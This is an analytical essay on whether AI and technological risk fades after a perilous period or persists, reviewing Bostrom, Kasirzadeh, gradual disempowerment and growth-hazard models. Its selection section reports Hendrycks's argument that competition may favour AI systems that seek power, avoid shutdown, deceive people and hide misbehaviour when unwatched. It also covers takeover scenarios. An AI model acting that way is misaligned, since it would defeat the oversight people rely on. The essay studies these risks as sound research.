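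- **Type 2b:** a great many people each gain from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up. Bostrom imagines a much worse version of global warming.
- **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden flaw, and people would go ahead with it even if they coordinated perfectly, because they believe it is safe.

Partial measures may not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would reduce the first type of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. A new weapon might devastate civilisation if one such person used it, or only if thousands did. Halving their number helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one.

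Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. Even if it is, the danger could end if people build strong enough policing and global governance. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a time of perils, but not with the hope that danger will fade by itself after one successful transition.

If it is true, we should expect dangerous capabilities to keep turning up in unrelated fields and to become cheap before protection against them is ready. Nuclear weapons fit only part of this pattern. They took the world by surprise, but few countries have built them, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one.

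### Antidotes from the same urn

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay posted on the Progress Forum, replies that some discoveries protect against dangerous ones. A cheap vaccine, for example, could neutralise an engineered virus. The essay assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, so the danger comes only from discovering technologies in certain orders. It concludes that people should pursue many discoveries at once, which makes it more likely that a danger and its antidote will arrive together.

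The benefit is small in the essay's own model. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50 percent chance that the black ball comes first. If they draw ten at a time, the chance falls only to about 45 percent. They would have to draw half the urn at once to reduce it to 25 percent. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, people drawing ten at a time would have about a 0.2 percent chance of never drawing a black ball before its antidote.

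People will therefore probably have to live through some periods when a danger exists without an antidote. The essay argues that faster progress shortens these periods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner used the same reasoning to conclude that faster growth can reduce a state risk.

A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that discovering a technology is not the same as deploying it. Someone may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a protective one may have to work everywhere all the time. The author replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. That definition makes the claim that every danger has an antidote much harder to believe. The claim is plausible for respiratory viruses, which masks and clean air can stop, but much less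 so for a misaligned superintelligence.

### A century of dangers in ten years

AI could make new dangers arrive much faster. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They acknowledge that slow experiments and equipment shortages would hold back some fields, but doubt that this would prevent a century of progress overall.

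They expect this progress to bring many "grand challenges" in quick succession, including AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power by whoever controls AI, and disputes over the rights of digital minds and the resources of space. Human decisions would not speed up to match. As an illustration, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

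The hazard could rise if AI speeds up research but not the installation of defences. Suppose a dangerous discovery appears every ten years, finding an antidote takes ten years, and installing it everywhere takes another ten. Each danger then stays open for twenty years, so on average two are open at once. If AI makes research ten times faster but installation still takes ten years, a new danger appears every year and stays open for eleven years, so on average eleven are open at once.

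Suppose also that there are twenty dangers, and each adds 0.1 percent a year to the hazard while it is open. At the old speed, they take about 220 years to pass, with a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. At the new speed, they take about 31 years, with a 20 percent chance. The yearly hazard is over five times higher at its worst, but the total risk is lower because each danger lasts about half as long. If rushed decisions made each danger twice as likely to end in catastrophe, the total risk would be 36 percent, and the new speed would no longer be safer.

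A rapid succession of challenges does not by itself imply a longer perilous period. If the list of dangers is finite, the period is shorter and more intense, with several peaks close together. If the list never ends, there is no perilous period in the usual sense, because the hazard stays at 1.1 percent a year instead of 0.2 percent. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones, which is one reason to expect a slowdown. But dangerous discoveries could become rarer without stopping.

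### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if no single system is powerful enough to do so. She contrasts decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

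In her account, a local failure first spreads through systems that depend on one another, as when the loss of one power station overloads the rest of the grid. The failures then make one another worse. Repeated damage leaves institutions less able to recover, until they reach a threshold beyond which a modest shock makes them collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to agree on basic facts, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war.

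This outcome requires harm to accumulate faster than people can repair it. Suppose AI does five points of damage a year and society repairs a tenth of the accumulated damage each year. The total levels off at 50 points, so if collapse happens at 80, society can carry on indefinitely. But if AI starts doing ten points of damage a year, the total rises from 50 toward 100 and passes 80 in about nine years. This could happen without any dramatic event along the way, although each recovery would leave more damage behind.

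Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread worldwide, but it also counts against her argument, because most economies recovered within a few years. The connections that spread a shock can also carry help. Her scenario also doesn't explain why the survivors of a worldwide collapse couldn't rebuild.

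She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. These could show which combinations of harm and repair are unstable, but researchers would also need real data on how quickly institutions recover.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a more specific way in which small changes could add up. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without them. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI can do almost all the work, this dependence disappears. The process has several steps:

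1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and easy to copy. Those that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.
2. Less income goes to wages, so ordinary people make up a smaller share of customers, and companies have less reason to produce what they want.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI companies and less from workers. They also need fewer human officials and soldiers, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
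4. AI systems create and spread more of the culture. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but an ideology that AI systems could spread would no longer need human followers.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, whereas others hope that aligned AI will end the danger.

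People might not notice for a long time, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people's total income grows 3 percent a year while the whole economy, including what AI systems produce for one another, grows 20 percent. After 20 years, people have 1.8 times as much income, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 percent to less than 5 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and other necessities.

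### Could owners, voters and advisers keep control?

Retired people in rich democracies have influence without working. They own property, vote in large numbers and receive pensions that politicians are afraid to cut. If everyone were in their position, losing jobs might not mean losing power. But today's pensioners live in states that depend on the labour of their children and neighbours, so they are not a complete test of what would happen if nobody's labour mattered.

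Owning AI companies would preserve people's income, since the profits would grow with the economy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership and redistribution could keep people prosperous, but still expect people to have less say in economic decisions. Most people would also still depend on the government to share the gains, because ownership is very unequal. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth.

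Voters could demand this, as long as governments still had to obey them. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares the problem to that of states that live on oil revenue and so need little from their citizens. It argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after people.

The comparison is useful, but *Position* overstates it by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman allow few political rights but have spent oil money on public services and jobs, so their citizens seem to have lost influence but live comfortably. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally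 make them less democratic. This record gives some support to acting early, but not to the claim that a government will necessarily stop serving workers once it stops needing them.

Honest and capable AI advisers could also help citizens understand complicated laws, notice manipulation, and organise with others who share their interests. This would counter the concern that AI-run institutions will become too complex for people to follow. But the advisers would have to serve their users rather than the companies that run them, and people would have to keep enough power to act on the advice.

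These replies suggest that disempowerment is avoidable, but they all rely on institutions that people would have to protect while they still had bargaining power. Most of the danger would then come while people were losing that power, and it could end if the institutions survived.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition could undermine such protections even if most people wanted to keep them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will evolve much as living things do. Natural selection requires variation, inherited traits, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and expand those that succeed. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to favour systems that gain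 power, avoid shutdown, and deceive people when deception is useful.

A small competitive advantage can be enough to make AI systems with little human oversight common. Suppose that these systems start as 1 percent of the total, and that the ratio of their number to the others' grows by 10 percent in each round of competition. After 48 rounds, they make up about half the total. This takes 48 years if each round lasts a year, but only four years if each lasts a month.

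*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies. It argues that people make decisions far more slowly than AI, so anyone who keeps people in charge gives up speed and profit. The paper considers such restraint unlikely to last while rivals could gain so much by abandoning it.

But people do much of the selecting. Farmers bred dogs and cattle to be easier to live with, and customers and regulators can likewise reject AI systems that behave badly. In the example above, a fine or loss of business that reduced the growth of unsupervised systems by more than 10 percent would reverse the trend. Such selection works only against faults that people can detect. If a system behaves badly only when nobody is watching, selecting against visible misbehaviour may produce systems that hide it better.

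Selection is a good reason to think that aligning one generation of AI would not end the danger, because its successors would still have to compete with less restrained systems. This argument applies much less if a few developers under common rules control which systems spread.

### When growth itself raises the hazard

Growiec and Prettner also model what happens if the risk of extinction grows with consumption. In their scenario, AI already runs the economy, and its activities have side effects such as new pollutants, more ways to start a war, or people's loss of purpose. They start from Aschenbrenner's first model, but point out that AI may spend nothing on safety if it takes control before anyone understands the side effects and nobody can correct its goals afterwards.

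In one version, the hazard grows only with the logarithm of consumption, C:

hazard per year = ε · ln C

Here ε (epsilon) sets how dangerous consumption is. If C starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate g, ln C equals g·t after t years. The hazard therefore rises by the same amount every year, even though consumption grows exponentially. Adding it up gives a cumulative risk of

H = ε · g · t² / 2

This grows without limit for any positive g, so extinction is eventually certain. The expected time to extinction is √(π / (2εg)). If ε is 0.001 and the economy grows 30 percent a year, that is about 72 years. At 1.75 percent, close to the historical average, it is about 300 years, which is only about four times as long even though growth is 17 times slower.

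As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stopping growth would only hold the hazard at the level it had already reached. If the hazard stays at m a year, the expected time to extinction is 1/m years.

In the other version, the hazard rises towards a ceiling, m̄, and gets no higher:

hazard per year = m̄ · (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

The constant ζ (zeta), which Growiec and Prettner set at 0.00005, controls how quickly the hazard approaches the ceiling. Extinction is still certain in the long run, but it can take much longer. With a ceiling of 0.1 percent a year and C starting at 1, humanity can expect to survive a little over 1,000 years at 30 percent growth and about 1,500 at 1.75 percent. The growth rate matters less because it affects only how soon the hazard nears the ceiling.

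The paper calculates how much risk a planner should accept in return for 30 percent growth. With a 3 percent discount rate and a fairly typical aversion to risk, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 0.28 percent. (One sentence gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and discussion give 0.28.) The planner would accept a lasting hazard only if it stayed below about 0.009 percent a year, or 0.9 percent a century. If the hazard rose with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would practically never accept it.

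These results show what would follow from a rising hazard, but they are not evidence that the hazard will rise, because Growiec and Prettner chose their formulas rather than estimating them from data. If people can still correct the AI's goals when they discover a side effect, Growiec and Prettner expect the hazard to rise and then fall, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. So the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone will be able to notice new dangers and pay to reduce them.

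They also describe a delayed danger that would come without such a warning. Suppose an AI system's goals leave out something that people need, such as fresh water, but the system has to keep providing it until the system invents a way to do without it. People would be safe until that invention and then die, so even a century of good results would not show that the risk had gone.

### What to watch over the next ten years

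These views make different predictions from the view that risk peaks and then falls. The table lists some that people could check within a decade.

| What to watch | If risk peaks and then falls | If it persists or compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses as new dangerous capabilities appear | Each wave is milder than the last | Waves are as bad or worse, and begin to overlap |
| Time from a dangerous capability to widespread protection | Gets shorter | Stays longer than the gap between new dangers |
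| Recovery from disruptions involving AI | Stays quick or speeds up | Slows down, and each shock leaves more damage |
| Government policy where wages are a shrinking share of income | Still responds to voters | Increasingly favours whoever owns or runs the AI |
| Companies that keep people in charge of major decisions | Stay competitive | Lose business to those that do not |

The near misses and the speed of protection mostly test whether new inventions keep the risk high. They are much weaker tests of gradual disempowerment, which could advance for years without a near miss. Government policy and the fate of cautious companies are better tests of that risk, especially in countries where AI replaces workers early. All these tests depend on when very capable AI arrives. If that happens only in the mid-2030s, someone who expects the risk to peak would not expect much of a decline by 2036.

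Other developments would fit all of these views: AI doing more of the world's work, wages shrinking as a share of income, serious incidents becoming more common at first, and a decade passing without an existential catastrophe. Rising living standards would not help decide between the views either, because Kulveit and colleagues think people could keep getting richer while losing control of the economy.
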